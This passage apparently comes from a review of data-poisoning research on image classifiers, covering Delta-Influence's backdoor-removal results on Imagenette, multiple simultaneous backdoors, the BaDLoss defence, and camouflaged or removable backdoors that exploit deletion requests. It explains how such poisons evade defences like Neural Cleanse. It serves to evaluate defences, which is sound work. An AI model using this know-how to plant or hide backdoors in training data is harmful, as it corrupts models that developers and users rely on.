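These numbers are very large compared with an average Imagenette class, which has about 947 training images. Witches' Brew takes its poisons from the target class, so the attacker would have altered nearly every image in it. A developer who deleted all the poisons would have almost no examples of that class left. The patch causes the same problem if all 858 poisons come from one victim class, but in that case the developer could keep the images and correct their labels.

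Delta-Influence again removed all three attacks. The next table gives its results for the two backdoors after retraining, when it started from one, five or ten misclassified images.

| Attack | Misread pictures used | Poisons found | Precision | Poison success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 1 | 100% | 49.0% | 0.8% | 79.7% |
| Patch trigger | 5 | 100% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 80.0% |
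| Patch trigger | 10 | 100% | 67.2% | 0.8% | 79.9% |
| Smooth trigger | 1 | 99.3% | 25.8% | 0% | 75.4% |
| Smooth trigger | 5 | 99.3% | 27.5% | 0.3% | 76.6% |
| Smooth trigger | 10 | 99.3% | 28.7% | 0.3% | 75.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that using more misread pictures improves precision and therefore accuracy. Precision did improve, and with the patch the method flagged about 420 clean images, down from about 890. But clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and with the smooth trigger it was slightly lower with ten pictures than with one. The claim about accuracy fits EK-FAC, the influence estimate that Delta-Influence builds on, much better.

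Precision rises from 17.6% on CIFAR-10 to 49.0% on Imagenette partly because poisons make up a larger share of the images. Flagging images at random would give a precision of 9% for the patch on Imagenette, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10.

EK-FAC also removed all three attacks on Imagenette, after succeeding in only three of six cases on the CIFAR datasets, so the Imagenette versions of the attacks may be easier to remove. The experiment supports the claim that Delta-Influence works on a second kind of data. It doesn't show how picture size alone affects the repair, because the pictures, the poison rates and the strength of the attacks all changed together.

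### False labels and general damage

None of the three attacks changes only the labels, so they leave out annotators' honest mistakes and deliberate label swaps. This is probably their most important gap. Breaking the link between a trigger and the false answer can be enough to repair a backdoored model, but after Interclass Confusion, which swaps labels between two classes, the model also has to learn to tell those classes apart. Delta-Influence could start from a cat image misclassified as a dog, but many ordinary errors look the same, and Li and colleagues did not test this.

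The three attacks also leave indiscriminate attacks untested. This gap may matter less because general damage lowers accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which makes it easier to notice, and because Pawelczyk and colleagues repaired most of it by fine-tuning on clean data. However, they gave each method the full list of poisons. A developer who starts from a single error would have trouble even telling which errors the attack had caused.

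### Several attacks at once

Researchers usually plant one attack per model, but a dataset collected from the web could contain several, because anyone can contribute to it. Alex and colleagues put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 and six into the German signs, each with its own target class and images. Together, the poisoned images made up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 10% of the signs. The networks learned all the backdoors fairly well, and accuracy on clean images fell only slightly.

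Some attacks made others more effective. A single-pixel trigger succeeded about 1% of the time when it was the only attack on the signs, but over 90% of the time when used alongside the others. The researchers suggest that training on a larger patch in the same corner had made the network more sensitive to that area.

Existing defences did badly, with a poison success rate of 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the signs, averaged over the defences and attacks. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and looks for one that is unusually small. This can fail when attackers target many classes, because small triggers are then common.

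BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, makes no assumption about how many attacks there are. It works in four steps:

1. Add 250 verified clean images to the training set and train for 30 epochs, recording every image's loss after each one.
2. Compare each image's sequence of losses with those of the 50 most similar verified images.
3. Discard the 40% of images whose losses differ most.
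4. Retrain on what is left.

A network learns some poisons faster than clean images and others more slowly, and the comparison can detect both. BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the signs. But discarding 40% of CIFAR-10 removes 20,000 images to catch about 4,000 poisons, so at least 16,000 of the discarded images are clean. With only one attack present, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 85.1% after BaDLoss, compared with 91.9% without a defence. Images from small classes may be affected most, since their losses are less stable.

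Several attacks at once would also complicate a search that starts from errors. Given one misclassified image, Delta-Influence would probably find the poisons behind one backdoor and miss the others. Using ten images could find even fewer poisons, because the method keeps only the training images that it flags for enough of the ten. If the ten errors came from different attacks, few poisons would be flagged often enough. The developer would first have to work out which errors came from the same attack.

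### Larger datasets and other networks

*Delta-Influence* uses a ResNet-18 and at most 50,000 training images in all its experiments. Schoepf and colleagues also test on a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches, and on the full ImageNet dataset. For ImageNet, they fine-tune an already trained network on the poisoned data for two epochs instead of training from scratch. This is a realistic way for a network to acquire a backdoor, but they test it with only their three triggers.

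Running the three attacks at ImageNet scale would be possible but slow. Detection on Imagenette took Li and colleagues about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor. ImageNet has more than a hundred times as many training images, so the same search would take over two days if the time grew in proportion, though several processors could share the work. The developer would also have to retrain or fine-tune a much larger model, so the number of clean images wrongly deleted and the choice of repair method would matter more than on CIFAR.

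### Attackers who expect the developer to unlearn

In all three attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data before training begins. For the two backdoors, the attacker must also put the trigger on test pictures later, but the third attack needs no further step. Some newer attacks rely on data being deleted later. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) introduced camouflaged poisoning, in which extra training images hide the effect of the poisons until someone has those images deleted. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues) describes removable backdoors, which an attacker can erase after use through an ordinary deletion request to hide the evidence.

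Di and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have since found defences against gradient matching, the method they used to make their poisons, and that these defences may stop their attack too. But they argue that the danger does not depend on any one way of making poisons. Testing on the three attacks cannot settle this disagreement, because it tests a model only once, after a single repair. A fuller test would measure the model's errors before and after each deletion, including deletions the developer had no reason to suspect.
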